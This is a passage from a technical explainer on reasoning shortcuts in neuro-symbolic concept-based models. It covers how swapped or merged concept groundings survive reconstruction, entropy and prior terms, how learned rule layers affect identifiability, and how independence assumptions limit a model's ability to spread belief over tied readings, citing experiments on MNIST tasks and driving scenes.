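A designer also cannot always tell whether the rules leave such a tie. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules has only one valid map is coNP-complete. Anyone shown a second valid map can check it quickly, but no known method can always confirm quickly that none exists.

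Conversely, if an objective scores the intended grounding above a swapped copy in the model class, at least one of its terms must change value under the swap. That term must use information beyond the answers and the rules, which are the same for both groundings. A concept label is the simplest example, because "this image shows a 0" is true under one grounding and false under the other.

An objective that changes under the swap can still favour the wrong reading. Suppose a designer of the two-bit task adds a penalty that is zero only when 30% of the reported bits are 1. The penalty favours the correct reading if 30% of the true bits are 1, but the flipped reading if 70% are. It therefore favours the correct reading only if the designer was right about the frequency.

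### Whether a swap is only a change of names

Many symmetries are not harmless renamings, in which the model still distinguishes everything it should but uses different names. For example, a network that swaps (2, 3) with (1, 4) and reads every other pair correctly has not renamed any digit. Its 2 means 1 in the output (2, 3) and 2 in every other pair, so relabeling the digits cannot correct it.

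Value relabellings and position exchanges are changes of names, and they are harmless as long as the model answers only the question it was trained on. Under a new rule β′, the swapped concepts remain safe only if σ is also a symmetry of β′. The ambulance that mistakes pedestrians for red lights fails for this reason. Similarly, a shared network that learned digits from addition modulo ten may be off by five on every digit. If an engineer reuses it for ordinary addition, the sum is wrong by exactly ten for the 50 of 100 digit pairs in which both digits are below five or both are five or more. For example, it reads 2 + 3 as 7 + 8 and answers 15.

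Marconato and colleagues also ran a task, MNIST-AddMul, in which the model sees three digit pairs and predicts their sum, their product or both. Trained with the semantic loss on sums alone, the model scored 99.5 out of 100 on answers and 0.0 on concepts. When it learned to predict sums and products together, it scored 99.8 on concepts. The sums allowed incorrect readings of the digits that the products ruled out, so a model trained only on sums would carry those readings into any later task that involved products.

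A swap causes the same problem for people who read the concepts as explanations as it does for a new rule, because they rely on each concept's name for its meaning. Anyone who knows which swap took place can easily undo it, but training on the answers doesn't reveal which one it was. For the network that may be off by five, one image that a person has labelled as a 0 is enough to tell whether it is. But this is a concept label, which is information the objective lacked.

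### Equal loss does not mean equal odds

The theorem describes which models score best, but which of them training reaches also depends on the starting weights, the architecture and the optimiser. These may favour one optimum over another that scores just as well, so the claim is only about what the objective guarantees. A designer whose runs all end with the intended concepts may have found a favourable starting point, but cannot tell this from the score.

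Xu offers some evidence that ties are a poor guide to how often shortcuts occur. Xu trained networks on digit arithmetic, with ten runs per task, and found 94 cases where the answer was right but a digit was wrong, all in products equal to 0. None occurred for twelve other answers that Xu's analysis had marked as ambiguous for a shared network. This is probably because any misreading of one factor leaves the product at 0 if the other factor is 0. If the product is nonzero, a misreading gives the right answer only if the network also misreads the other factor in a way that compensates. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the errors moved to 7.

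Xu also simulated independent misreadings at each model's own error rates. The simulated errors fell in the same place, but there were only 6.2 per run against 9.4 in the trained models, so training adds errors that independent misreadings do not explain. These are occasional errors on single inputs. The networks have not settled on a swapped grounding, because multiplication has no symmetry that a shared network could adopt. The errors show that the number of readings that tie for an answer does not predict how often each occurs, but they don't measure the odds between two complete groundings.

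Those odds are exactly even when σ only permutes the network's output units, as a → a + 5 does for ten digit outputs, and the designer draws the starting weights of all the output units independently from the same distribution. Any set of starting weights is then as likely as its permuted copy. Because the loss is invariant, the gradient at the permuted weights is the permuted gradient. Two runs that start from such a pair and see the data in the same order therefore remain permuted copies of each other at every step, so whenever one ends at the intended reading, the other ends at the swapped one.

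For addition modulo ten with a shared network, a run that reaches a perfect score therefore has a probability of exactly one half of having learned the right digits. This is no longer guaranteed if the network was already trained on digits. It is also not guaranteed when only the best scores are tied, as in MNIST-EvenOdd, because the two runs then receive different gradients during training. The result also does not give the odds between different orbits, such as between one-to-one readings and mergers.

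### When the model learns the rules as well

Everything above assumes that people supply the rules. Many concept-based models instead learn both the concepts and the step from concepts to answers, using a layer simple enough for a person to inspect for that step. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of shortcuts to these models.

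If the rule layer is learned, σ need not be a symmetry of the rules. Let b(c) be the learned layer and σ any one-to-one map. The swapped extractor followed by b(σ⁻¹(c)) gives the same answers as the original pair, because the new layer undoes the swap before it applies the old rule. For the exclusive-or of two bits, the number of tied one-to-one readings rises from 4 to 4! = 24. For a shared network that learns digits from sums, it rises from one to 10! = 3,628,800.

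One of the models that Bortolotti and colleagues trained on digit sums learned such a scrambled code. It used output 0 for the digit 4 and output 1 for the digit 3, so its learned table gave 7 for 0 and 1. When the researchers matched the outputs to the true digits, the table became the ordinary addition table.

They do not count this as a failure. Under their definition, a model has the intended semantics if its concepts equal the true ones up to reordering the positions and renaming the values one-to-one within each position, and if its rule layer undoes both changes. Any other model that reaches the maximum likelihood is a joint reasoning shortcut. Under this definition, the names have no meaning until someone compares the outputs with concept annotations after training.

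Of the 24 one-to-one readings of two bits, 8 meet the definition and 16 do not. In one of the 16, the first output is the first bit, but the second output is 1 when the two bits are equal. The rule layer then only has to negate the second output, and the second bit no longer has an output of its own. If there are at least two concepts, any network that reads the whole input can learn readings of this kind, whatever the task. Adding tasks that share the concepts does not remove these readings if the model also learns the rules for those tasks. Bortolotti and colleagues show that extra tasks can at best eliminate the readings that merge different concept lists, which leaves all |G|! one-to-one maps, where |G| is the number of concept lists.

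Restricting the network helps, but learned rules still admit many more shortcuts than fixed ones. Suppose one shared network reads two digits from 0 to 3, and the answer is whether their sum is odd. If the rule is fixed, the network must either preserve the parity of every digit or reverse it for every digit. In either case, it can map each digit to one of two digits, so there are 2 × 2⁴ = 32 possible maps, 31 of them shortcuts.

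If the network learns the rule as a table, it can give the digits any names as long as no even digit shares a name with an odd digit. Of these maps, 24 give every digit its own name and have the intended semantics. Another 48 merge either the even digits or the odd digits, and 12 merge both. Merging one pair leaves 7 of the table's 16 entries unused, and merging both leaves 12. Each unused entry can be 0 or 1, so there are 48 × 2⁷ + 12 × 2¹² = 55,296 joint shortcuts.

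Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 ordinary and about 100,000 joint shortcuts for what they describe as the digits 0 to 4. These figures seem to refer to four digits, because five would allow 180 maps even under the fixed rule. Both figures are about twice the direct count. For the largest case they count, they report about 262,000 ordinary shortcuts and 5.4 × 10²⁰ joint ones. Most of that gap comes from tables that differ only in entries the model never uses. Removing these duplicates leaves about 4.2 million joint shortcuts, 16 times the ordinary number.

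The main positive result is an identifiability theorem, the learned-rule version of the theorem that a task without deterministic shortcuts has no shortcuts. It makes the same assumptions: inputs determine concepts, concepts determine answers, and hedging between concept lists with different answers makes the model less certain. If the task also has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model with the highest possible likelihood has the intended semantics. The proof excludes hedged models. A perfect likelihood requires certainty about every answer, but without deterministic shortcuts, a hedging extractor would have to mix two maps that disagree on some answer, which would make it less than certain.

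The theorem is compatible with the invariance argument because it does not recover the names. It guarantees only that all the remaining ties are between acceptable renamings. The absence of deterministic joint shortcuts is a demanding condition, since the irregular one-to-one readings violate it whenever a network reads several concepts from the whole input. Adding two digits with a shared network satisfies the condition, because if the network gave two different digits a and b the same name, the rule layer would receive the same input for (a, a) and (b, b), although their sums differ. All 10! remaining readings are therefore renamings.

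The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. The table gives average F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for three models that learn the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues matched the concept names to the true ones before scoring, so renaming the concepts alone does not lower a score.

| Model | Sum: answers | Sum: concepts | Parity of the sum: answers | Parity of the sum: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
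| Concept bottleneck network | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning (learned rule table, fuzzy logic) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| The same with probabilistic logic | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

On the parity task, the two models with learned tables used only two of the ten digit names in all five runs, one for the even digits and another for the odd ones. There are 90 such readings and 3,628,800 one-to-one readings with the same score, so training evidently did not reach all optima with equal probability. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the result to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest function that fits.

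Such a solution can also produce wrong answers once the data change. In another version of the parity task, the training set contained every kind of digit pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit this set by reporting the parity of each digit and subtracting the second from the first, which gives −1 on the missing pairs. The concept bottleneck network scored 0.99 on the kinds of pair it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind. Supervising the rule layer alone left the score on the missing pairs at 0.01, and labelling all the concepts raised it to 0.40. That score reached 0.97 only with both kinds of supervision in full.

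## Reconstruction: every concept kept apart, but under the wrong name

An extractor that uses only two of the ten digit names, as the models with learned tables did on the parity task, discards most of what the images show. If it gives every odd digit the same name, nobody can tell from that name whether the image was a 3 or a 7. A designer can penalise this by adding a second network, the decoder, which has to rebuild the input from the extractor's output. The penalty for rebuilding it badly is called the reconstruction term, and it needs no labels because the image is the target.

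Concepts alone cannot rebuild an image, since two people write the same 7 differently. Marconato and colleagues therefore let the extractor output a list z of continuous style variables next to the concepts c. The penalty for an input x is

R(x) = −E[ log p(x|c, z) ],

where p(x|c, z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image and E is the average over the c and z that the extractor produces for x. Training maximises the log-likelihood minus some multiple of R.

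### What the term forbids

Leave style aside for now, and suppose the decoder only has to recover the true concept list g from the learned list c. The penalty is zero only if the decoder gives g probability one for every c that the extractor outputs for g. If the extractor outputs the same c for two different lists g′ and g″, the decoder's probabilities for them add up to at most one. They cannot both equal one, so the penalty stays above zero. Perfect reconstruction therefore requires

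α(g′) ≠ α(g″) for every two different lists g′ and g″ in supp(G).

Conversely, if α satisfies this condition, each learned list comes from a single true list, so a decoder that stores this correspondence reaches a penalty of zero. The condition compares the extractor's outputs with each other, not with the true concepts, so the term only prevents the extractor from merging different true lists.

Reconstruction also rules out partial merging if every combination of concepts occurs in training. There are then as many true lists of concepts as learned ones, and each true list needs at least one learned list to itself, so an extractor can't spread its probability over several. With incomplete data, some learned lists are spare, and an extractor can spread probability over them without any loss in reconstruction.

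In the driving example, suppose all four scenes are equally common. The merged extractor gives three of them the same output, so the best decoder assigns each of the three a probability of 1/3. The loss is log 3 on those scenes and zero on the fourth, an average of 0.82 (using natural logarithms). The swapped extractor has zero loss, because the decoder can learn to draw a pedestrian whenever the extractor outputs "red light". Of the 27 label-preserving maps for this rule, reconstruction rules out the 21 that merge scenes and leaves the 6 that are one-to-one.

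The result relies on an assumption by Marconato and colleagues that c depends only on the true concepts and z only on the true style, and that the decoder keeps the two apart in the same way. The penalty itself does not enforce this. Without the assumption, an extractor could map every digit to the same concept and encode each digit's identity in z. The decoder could then reconstruct the input perfectly, even though c would not distinguish the digits.

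The reconstruction term is also hard to use on complex images. To rebuild a pedestrian in a dashcam frame, a model has to separate the person from the background, which it cannot do from raw pixels without extra information such as bounding boxes. Marconato and colleagues therefore call reconstruction impractical for such inputs in their overview. In theory, the term is well suited to removing the shortcut that merges pedestrians with another concept, but that shortcut appears in the kind of task where the term is hardest to apply.

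### Why a swap costs nothing

Take any extractor and decoder, and any one-to-one map σ on concept lists. The swapped extractor outputs c with probability p(σ⁻¹(c)|x) and leaves the style variables as they were. Pair it with a decoder that first undoes the swap and then draws as before:

p_σ(x|c, z) = p(x|σ⁻¹(c), z).

For a given z, the penalty of the swapped pair is

−Σ p(σ⁻¹(c)|x) · log p(x|σ⁻¹(c), z), summed over every c.

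Now write c = σ(c′). Because σ is one-to-one on a finite set, c′ runs through every list exactly once as c does, and σ⁻¹(c) is simply c′. The sum becomes

−Σ p(c′|x) · log p(x|c′, z), summed over every c′,

which is the original penalty. Each term has moved from c′ to σ(c′) and kept its value. Averaging over z and over the images changes nothing, since both are the same for the two pairs. For a network that is off by five on every digit, this means that the extractor outputs 2 for an image of a 7 and the decoder draws a 7 when its input is 2.

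The proof holds for any reconstruction quality, whether or not σ is a symmetry of the rules. Every one-to-one map leaves the reconstruction term unchanged, so the log-likelihood determines which of these maps remain optimal.

The starting weights do not help either. For addition modulo ten with a shared network, the network remains equally likely to learn the right digits or the digits shifted by five, provided that the designer also draws the decoder's starting weights from a distribution that is the same for every input unit. The swap then permutes the extractor's output units and the decoder's input units together, and the starting points before and after it are equally likely.

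### A decoder that cannot follow the swap

The proof requires an architecture that can represent the relabelled decoder. This is usually easy. If each concept value has its own input unit, renaming values or exchanging positions only rearranges the input units, and the decoder can undo this by rearranging the weights in its first layer. An irregular map is harder to undo. If it swaps (2, 3) with (1, 4), the decoder has to combine both learned digits before it can draw either image.

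A decoder that draws each image from its own digit alone cannot do this. It also cannot reconstruct the images if the extractor swaps the two positions, because it would have to draw the first image from the second digit. Such a decoder restricts the extractor considerably. If every combination of digits occurs, the first learned digit has to determine the first true digit, and since each has ten possible values, the learned digit can only be a renaming of the true one. The same holds for the second digit. The extractor may still read both images at once, but the only remaining solutions are the one-to-one solutions of a model with a separate network per position. There is one such solution for ordinary addition, two for exclusive-or on two bits, and ten for addition modulo ten.

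This works only when the input already comes in separate pieces. It also depends on how the decoder is built, so the reconstruction term alone does not explain why it works.

A decoder fixed in advance cannot adjust to an extractor that swaps concepts. When the extractor that is off by five reads an image of a 7 as 2, a decoder that always draws the digit it is given draws a 2, and the reconstruction loss increases. But building that decoder requires knowing which images show a 7, which amounts to having concept labels.

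### Three bits

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested reconstruction on the exclusive-or of three bits, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd. Four triples give 0 (000, 011, 101 and 110) and four give 1 (001, 010, 100 and 111), so the answers alone allow 4⁴ · 4⁴ = 65,536 maps.

Under perfect reconstruction, no two triples may go to the same place. The first triple in each group has four options, the next has three, and so on, which gives

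4! · 4! = 576 maps.

The term has removed more than 99% of the solutions, but 575 of the 576 that remain are shortcuts. There are 6 ways to reorder the bits and 4 ways to flip none or exactly two of them, so 24 of the 576 maps, including the intended one, only reorder the bits or rename their values. The other 552 are irregular. For example, one exchanges 000 with 011 and leaves the other six triples alone, so the meaning of the last two learned bits depends on the first.

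The experiment isolated this problem. One small network received the true bits directly and output the learned bits, a second network rebuilt the true bits from the learned bits, and DeepProbLog computed the answer. The training data covered all eight combinations without noise. The paper shows two confusion matrices comparing the true concepts with the learned ones, one for a model trained on the answers alone and one for a model trained with the reconstruction term as well.

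In both, the learned concepts always lead to the right answer, and in the second they also let the decoder rebuild the input. Neither matrix shows the intended grounding. The model with reconstruction reached the best possible value of both terms and still had the wrong bits.

One matrix for each objective shows that the shortcut survives, but not how often. If the designer draws the starting weights from the same distribution for every bit position, in both networks, the six orders of the bits are equally likely, so the intended grounding can appear in at most one run in six, however good the reconstruction.

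A decoder that rebuilt each bit from its own learned bit would rule out more of the 576 maps, leaving only the intended one and the three that flip two of the bits.

### When merging is the only problem

Reconstruction can be enough to rule out shortcuts when all of a task's shortcuts merge concepts. This is the case for MNIST-Half with a shared network, where one of the two shortcuts merges 2 with 4 and the other merges 1 with 3.

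Whether the reconstruction term rules out the shortcuts depends on the decoder, because neither shortcut merges any of the four training pairs. A decoder that receives both learned digits can rebuild every pair, so the term does not rule out either shortcut. The term does rule them out if a single decoder draws each digit image separately, because that decoder has to draw both a 2 and a 4 from the same input under one shortcut, and both a 1 and a 3 under the other. If the four pairs are equally common, the lowest possible reconstruction loss per pair is 0.48 for the first shortcut and 0.35 for the second, compared with zero for the correct reading. Only the intended map then optimises both terms.

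With a decoder of this kind, reconstruction demands that every digit in the data get its own name. Takemura and colleagues impose the same condition when they restrict their analysis to one-to-one maps, so their counts of one-to-one shortcuts also tell what reconstruction would leave behind:

| Task, with one shared network | Readings that fit the answers | Readings left after perfect reconstruction |
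|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 3 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 36 | 2 |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 2 | 2 |
| Addition modulo ten | 2 | 2 |

For MNIST-EvenOdd, the only reading left besides the intended one is the shift by five. The models that Marconato and colleagues trained on this task with a reconstruction term still read almost no digits correctly. In the last two rows, the term rules out no readings because none of them merged any concepts.

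Reconstruction therefore penalises shortcuts that merge concepts but, as long as the decoder can adapt, not those that permute them, so it leaves every symmetry of the rules intact. Marconato and colleagues make the same distinction between merging and permuting in their 2026 overview. With only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 in training, the reconstruction term penalises a model that reads both 2 and 5 as 4, but not the model from the first section that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6. Of the 60 readings that fit both sums, 36 give the four digits different names and so survive.

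Diagnostics that detect merged concepts also miss swapped ones. The overview describes a measure called collapse, the share of possible concept lists that the model never outputs. The merged driving extractor outputs two of four lists and scores 0.5. The swapped one outputs all four and scores 0, the same as a correct extractor.

### Adding a prior over the concepts

Many autoencoders also contain a prior, a distribution π(c) that states in advance how common each concept list should be. The variational autoencoder, a widely used kind, penalises the extractor for departing from it:

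Σ p(c|x) · log[ p(c|x) / π(c) ], summed over every c.

Applying the same substitution to the swapped extractor gives the same sum with π(σ(c)) in place of π(c). The penalty is therefore unchanged whenever σ maps each list to an equally probable one under the prior. A uniform prior gives all lists the same probability, so the penalty is unchanged under every σ and cannot break any tie between the original and swapped extractors.

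Other priors can break some ties and leave others. For the exclusive-or of two bits, suppose the prior makes each bit independently 1 with probability 0.3. Then 00 has probability 0.49, 01 and 10 have 0.21 each, and 11 has 0.09. Flipping both bits swaps 00 with 11, which have different probabilities, so the prior breaks that tie. Exchanging the positions only swaps 01 with 10, which are equally likely, so that tie remains.

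*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) tests a prior aimed at this exchange. The task is adding two digits, and the method includes an ordering prior that penalises reading the digits in the wrong positions. Nine of ten runs came close to the correct concepts, compared with none of ten for DeepProbLog and for each of three other methods.

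The average concept score (F1) was 0.92, compared with 0.21 to 0.26 for the others, but this score comes from a decoding step that uses the prior again when it picks the concepts. The network's own output scored only 0.50, so an engineer who reused the network without the prior would lose much of the correction. The designer also has to supply the ordering, because a sum is the same whichever digit comes first.

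## Entropy terms, and spreading belief over the tied readings

Designers also add terms based on entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ bits. It is zero when one value has probability one and highest when all values are equally probable. An entropy term needs no labels and, unlike reconstruction, no decoder. Designers use entropy in three ways:

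- A confidence term lowers the entropy of p(c|x) for each input, so that the extractor commits to one concept list per image.
- An even-use term raises the entropy of each concept's average over the whole data set, so that the extractor uses all the values of a concept about equally often.
- A spreading term divides the belief for each input among all the concept lists that fit the answer, so that the extractor does not commit to a reading it has no evidence for.

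### Confidence and even use under a swap

A swap gives the same probabilities to different concept lists, so the entropy of a prediction is the same for every one-to-one map σ. For example, the half-trained exclusive-or network that gave 00, 01, 10 and 11 the probabilities 0.24, 0.56, 0.06 and 0.14 has an entropy of 1.60 bits, as do its three swapped copies. Any extractor that is certain of its output has zero entropy, even if it merges concepts. A confidence term therefore excludes hedged solutions but does not distinguish between deterministic ones. Some methods that look for true answers inside language models use a similar term.

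For even use, Marconato and colleagues tested the penalty

1 − (1/k) Σ H[p(cᵢ)], summed over the k concepts.

Here p(cᵢ) is the extractor's prediction for concept i, averaged over the data, and H is the entropy divided by its maximum. The penalty is zero only if every concept takes all its values equally often. Earlier work on DeepProbLog found that this penalty improves the learned concepts.

If a bit is 1 in 30% of the images, its entropy is 0.881 bits. An extractor that flips the bit reports 1 in 70% of the images and gets the same entropy, because the formula contains the same two numbers in the other order. Exchanging two positions only reorders the sum over positions. The entropy penalty is therefore the same for all value relabellings and position exchanges.

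Encouraging even use of the concepts penalises many mergers. In the driving example with four equally common scenes, the correct extractor and the swapped one both report each concept in half of the scenes, so their penalty is zero. The merged extractor reports a red light in three of the four scenes and a pedestrian in none, so its penalty is 0.59.

However, the penalty is computed for each concept separately, so it does not prevent some mergers. For example, suppose the task is the exclusive-or of three bits, with all eight lists equally common. An extractor can send two of the four lists with answer 0 to 000 and the other two to 011, and two of the four lists with answer 1 to 100 and the other two to 111. It gets every answer right, and the penalty is zero because each bit is 1 half of the time. But the extractor uses only four of the eight lists, which reconstruction would rule out.

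### When even use favours the wrong reading

Irregular maps can change the penalty in the wrong direction. Suppose that the three bits are independent and each is 1 in 30% of the examples. The list 000 then has probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and 011 has probability 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063. A shortcut that swaps these two lists and leaves the other six unchanged keeps every answer correct, because both lists have the answer 0. The extractor now outputs 011 in 34.3% of the examples instead of 6.3%, which raises the share of ones in each of the second and third bits from 30% to 58%.

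| Reading | First bit | Second bit | Third bit | Even-use penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 30%, 0.881 bits | 30%, 0.881 bits | 30%, 0.881 bits | 0.119 |
| 000 and 011 exchanged | 30%, 0.881 bits | 58%, 0.981 bits | 58%, 0.981 bits | 0.052 |

The even-use term breaks this tie in favour of the shortcut. Reconstruction and confidence do not help, since the exchange leaves both unchanged.

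If all eight lists are equally common, they stay equally common under every one-to-one map, so all 576 one-to-one solutions have a penalty of zero. If the lists are not equally common but each true bit equals 1 half the time, the term can favour the intended reading over an irregular one, because an irregular map usually unbalances the bits. To aim for the true share of 30% instead, the designer would have to know it.

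### Digit sums with missing pairs

Marconato and colleagues tested an entropy term that encourages even use of the concepts, reconstruction, and a few concept labels on MNIST-EvenOdd, where training covers only 16 of the 100 digit pairs. One shared network processed both digits, and the concept labels covered only the digits 4 and 9.

In theory, these added terms and labels should be enough. Of the 36 readings that fit the sums, only the intended one and the shift by five give each of the ten digits a different value. If the 16 pairs are equally common, these two readings have an even-use penalty of 0.02, and every other reading has a higher one. For example, a reading that calls every digit 3, 5 or 7 has a penalty of 0.53. A label for either the 4 or the 9 then rules out the shift. The two labels should be enough even without the other terms, because the label for 4 fixes all the even digits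 and the label for 9 fixes all the odd ones.

The table shows the average concept scores (F1, out of 100) over ten runs.

| Added to the answers | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Even use | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and even use | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38.1 |
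| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Even use and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without concept labels, only Logic Tensor Networks with the even-use term learned a substantial share of the digits, and with that term alone their answer score fell from 98.1 to 81.9. With DeepProbLog, the even-use term raised the answer score from 85.1 to 98.1 while the concept score stayed at 0.1, so the term would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the answers.

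The labels for 4 and 9 were not enough on their own, even though they make the intended reading the only one that satisfies everything. In the DeepProbLog run whose concepts the paper shows, the model misread even the 4s and 9s. For Logic Tensor Networks, the labels interfered with the main objective, and the researchers had to give them a weight of only 0.01. So training may not find the best solution even when there is only one. Combining even use with the labels worked for both methods, probably because even use steers training away from readings that merge digits, so the labels only have to rule out the shift.

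With the semantic loss, by contrast, using the concepts evenly did not help. In this implementation, a separate neural layer predicts the answers from the concept scores, so the answers can be right even when the concepts are wrong. Marconato and colleagues suggest that this flexibility explains the result.

These results are a poor test of the invariance argument because all but one of the shortcuts merge digits. Several models also had answer scores well below perfect, so some of their errors come from incomplete training.

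### Driving scenes

The same paper tested even use on BDD-OIA, the dashcam data set, with about 16,000 training frames and DeepProbLog as the only method. It reports no run with reconstruction. Without concept labels, the even-use term raised the concept score from 39.4 to 48.1 and the action score from 71.4 to 72.1. It also cut the standard deviation of the concept score across runs from 6.2 to 0.3. With concept labels, it raised the concept score only from 60.5 to 61.7.

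The term that encourages even use does help, but its target is wrong for this data. The paper's counts of annotated frames range from 150 for the rarest concept to 7,805 for the most common, so none of the 21 concepts appears in half of the frames. The term probably helps because it discourages the model from using very few concept lists. Even so, for some actions the model gave every scene the same concept list, whatever the true concepts were.

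For left turns, this collapse happened even with concept labels. In many frames, the annotations marked the concepts required for a left turn as absent, so the model learned to predict that they were absent.

BDD-OIA is not a better test of symmetry than the digit task, because the main failure there is merging and the models are far from fitting the data perfectly. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues still describe effective mitigation without a significant annotation cost as an open problem.

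### A model that admits the tie

If two readings score equally under the objective, a model can give probability to both. For an exclusive-or with the answer 1, it would give 01 and 10 a probability of one half each. If a rule has n lists that lead to the answer y, a spreading term pushes the probability of each toward 1/n. Researchers call a model that divides its belief among tied readings shortcut-aware.

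A model that divides its belief evenly among the tied lists is compatible with the invariance argument, because every symmetry leaves it unchanged. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf show that no other division has this property. If the symmetries can turn any tied list into any other, a belief that they all leave unchanged must give every tied list the same probability.

An objective that requires belief to be divided evenly among the tied readings penalises the intended grounding and its swapped copies equally. A designer therefore cannot combine it with a confidence term, which favours exactly the models that the objective penalises.

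### Why independent concepts cannot share belief

Most neuro-symbolic predictors treat concepts as independent given the input, because this makes the probability of an answer much faster to compute. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves that such models can almost never spread belief evenly over the tied readings.

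For the exclusive-or, let p be the probability that the first bit is 1 and q the probability that the second is. If the answer is 1, a model that always gets it right must give no probability to 11, so pq = 0, and none to 00, so (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0. The only solutions are p = 0 and q = 1, which makes the model certain of 01, and p = 1 and q = 0, which makes it certain of 10. A model that sets both p and q to one half gives each of the four lists a probability of 0.25, so it gives the correct answer a probability of only one half.

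The driving rule has the same problem. Dividing belief evenly among the three scenes that require a stop gives the red light and the pedestrian a probability of 2/3 each. Two independent detectors with these probabilities would give the empty road a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, although the requirement to stop rules it out.

For yes-or-no concepts, independent predictions can spread belief over all the tied lists only if these are exactly those that share certain fixed values and leave the remaining bits free. For example, if the answer is the first bit, the model can be certain of that bit and undecided about the second. But this rule ignores the second concept, and van Krieken and colleagues consider such rules meaningless in practice. Independent models can represent every possible division of belief among tied lists only if each list ties with at most one other, which differs from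 it in a single bit.

Assuming independence can also be wrong when there are no shortcuts. If something blocks part of a car's view, the image no longer determines the concepts, and under the right belief several of them may depend on each other. Languages such as DeepProbLog can express these dependencies with extra variables, but the standard benchmarks use a fixed program that leaves these variables out.

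### Training models to be unsure

van Krieken and colleagues trained models on pairs of images showing 0s and 1s, labelled with their exclusive-or. With a shared network and independent bits, all 20 runs learned the answers, and 11 of them learned the flip. This is close to the even odds that the symmetry implies.

They also trained two kinds of model that do not assume independence. A joint model has one output for each of the four concept lists. An autoregressive model predicts the first bit and then uses it to predict the second. Each model was trained either with the ordinary objective or with the even division as its target. For comparison, the researchers used a second task in which the answer is 0 only when both images show a 1. This task has no shortcuts for a shared network, since the network can learn what a 1 looks like from the pairs of 1s and then what a 0 looks like from the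 mixed pairs. Faronius and Dos Martires had used this task to argue that assuming independence does little harm.

The table gives the share of correct concepts and the calibration error, both in percent. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a model that is 50% confident and right half the time has an error of zero.

| Model and objective | Exclusive-or: concepts | Exclusive-or: calibration error | Task without shortcuts: concepts | Task without shortcuts: calibration error |
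|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary | 45.0 | 55.0 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| Independent, even division | 46.3 | 28.7 | 46.3 | 30.2 |
| Joint, ordinary | 53.6 | 45.0 | 69.3 | 29.7 |
| Joint, even division | 45.6 | 6.6 | 75.7 | 0.8 |
| Autoregressive, ordinary | 45.0 | 55.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Autoregressive, even division | 51.0 | 10.2 | 88.8 | 15.0 |

On the exclusive-or, the independent model's 45.0 is the average of nine runs that got almost every bit right and eleven that got almost every bit wrong, nearly all with high confidence. With the even division as the target, the joint and autoregressive models had much lower calibration errors and kept answer accuracy above 99%. They still got only about half the bits right, which is the best an undecided model can do.

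The independent model learned nothing from this target, because its loss weights the logarithms of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q equally whether the answer is 0 or 1. That loss is lowest when p and q are both one half for every input.

Spreading belief can also discard knowledge, as the task without shortcuts shows. The independent model learned the concepts in that task almost perfectly, while the joint model with the even division got 75.7% of them right, with a calibration error of only 0.8%. Guessing from the answer alone, without seeing the images, would do about as well. Whenever at least one image is a 0, three lists fit the answer, and guessing 0 for each image is right two times in three. Otherwise both bits are certainly 1, so overall accuracy is about 75% if the four combinations are equally common.

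van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a well-designed autoregressive model can handle both tasks. However, it did so with two different objectives. With the ordinary one, it learned the concepts in the task without shortcuts but was overconfident on the exclusive-or. With the even division, its calibration on the exclusive-or was much better, but it lost 11 points of concept accuracy on the other task. A designer would have to know in advance which kind of task it is.

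### Averaging over several readings

A model can also spread its belief over only the readings that its architecture leaves open. In addition modulo ten, for example, a shared network might see images of a 7 and an 8 with the label 5. Ten digit pairs have this label, and spreading belief evenly over all of them makes every value equally likely for each digit. But the shared network has only two possible readings, the correct one and the shift by five. Averaging the two puts half of the belief on (7, 8) and half on (2, 3), which narrows each digit down to two values.

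An ensemble, which trains several models and averages their predictions, can spread belief over the tied readings. BEARS, a method that Marconato and others proposed in 2024, trains the members to disagree about the concepts. Even if each member treats the concepts as independent, the averaged prediction can make them dependent. If one member is certain of 01 and another is certain of 10, their average gives each reading a probability of one half. The answer remains certain because both members get it right.

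Simply training several copies of a model is less reliable. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf built two ensembles of ten ordinary models on an exclusive-or task. One had a calibration error of 0.589 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other had 0.005 because its members happened to split evenly between the two readings. If each model picks a reading at random, ten models split five to five only about a quarter of the time.

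Their own method needs only one trained model. It averages the model's prediction over all the symmetries in the group S:

p̄(c|x) = (1/|S|) Σ p(σ⁻¹(c)|x), summed over every σ in S.

Every swapped copy has the same answer probabilities as the original model, so their average does too. Where the rules identify a concept, no symmetry in S moves it, so the model can remain confident about it.

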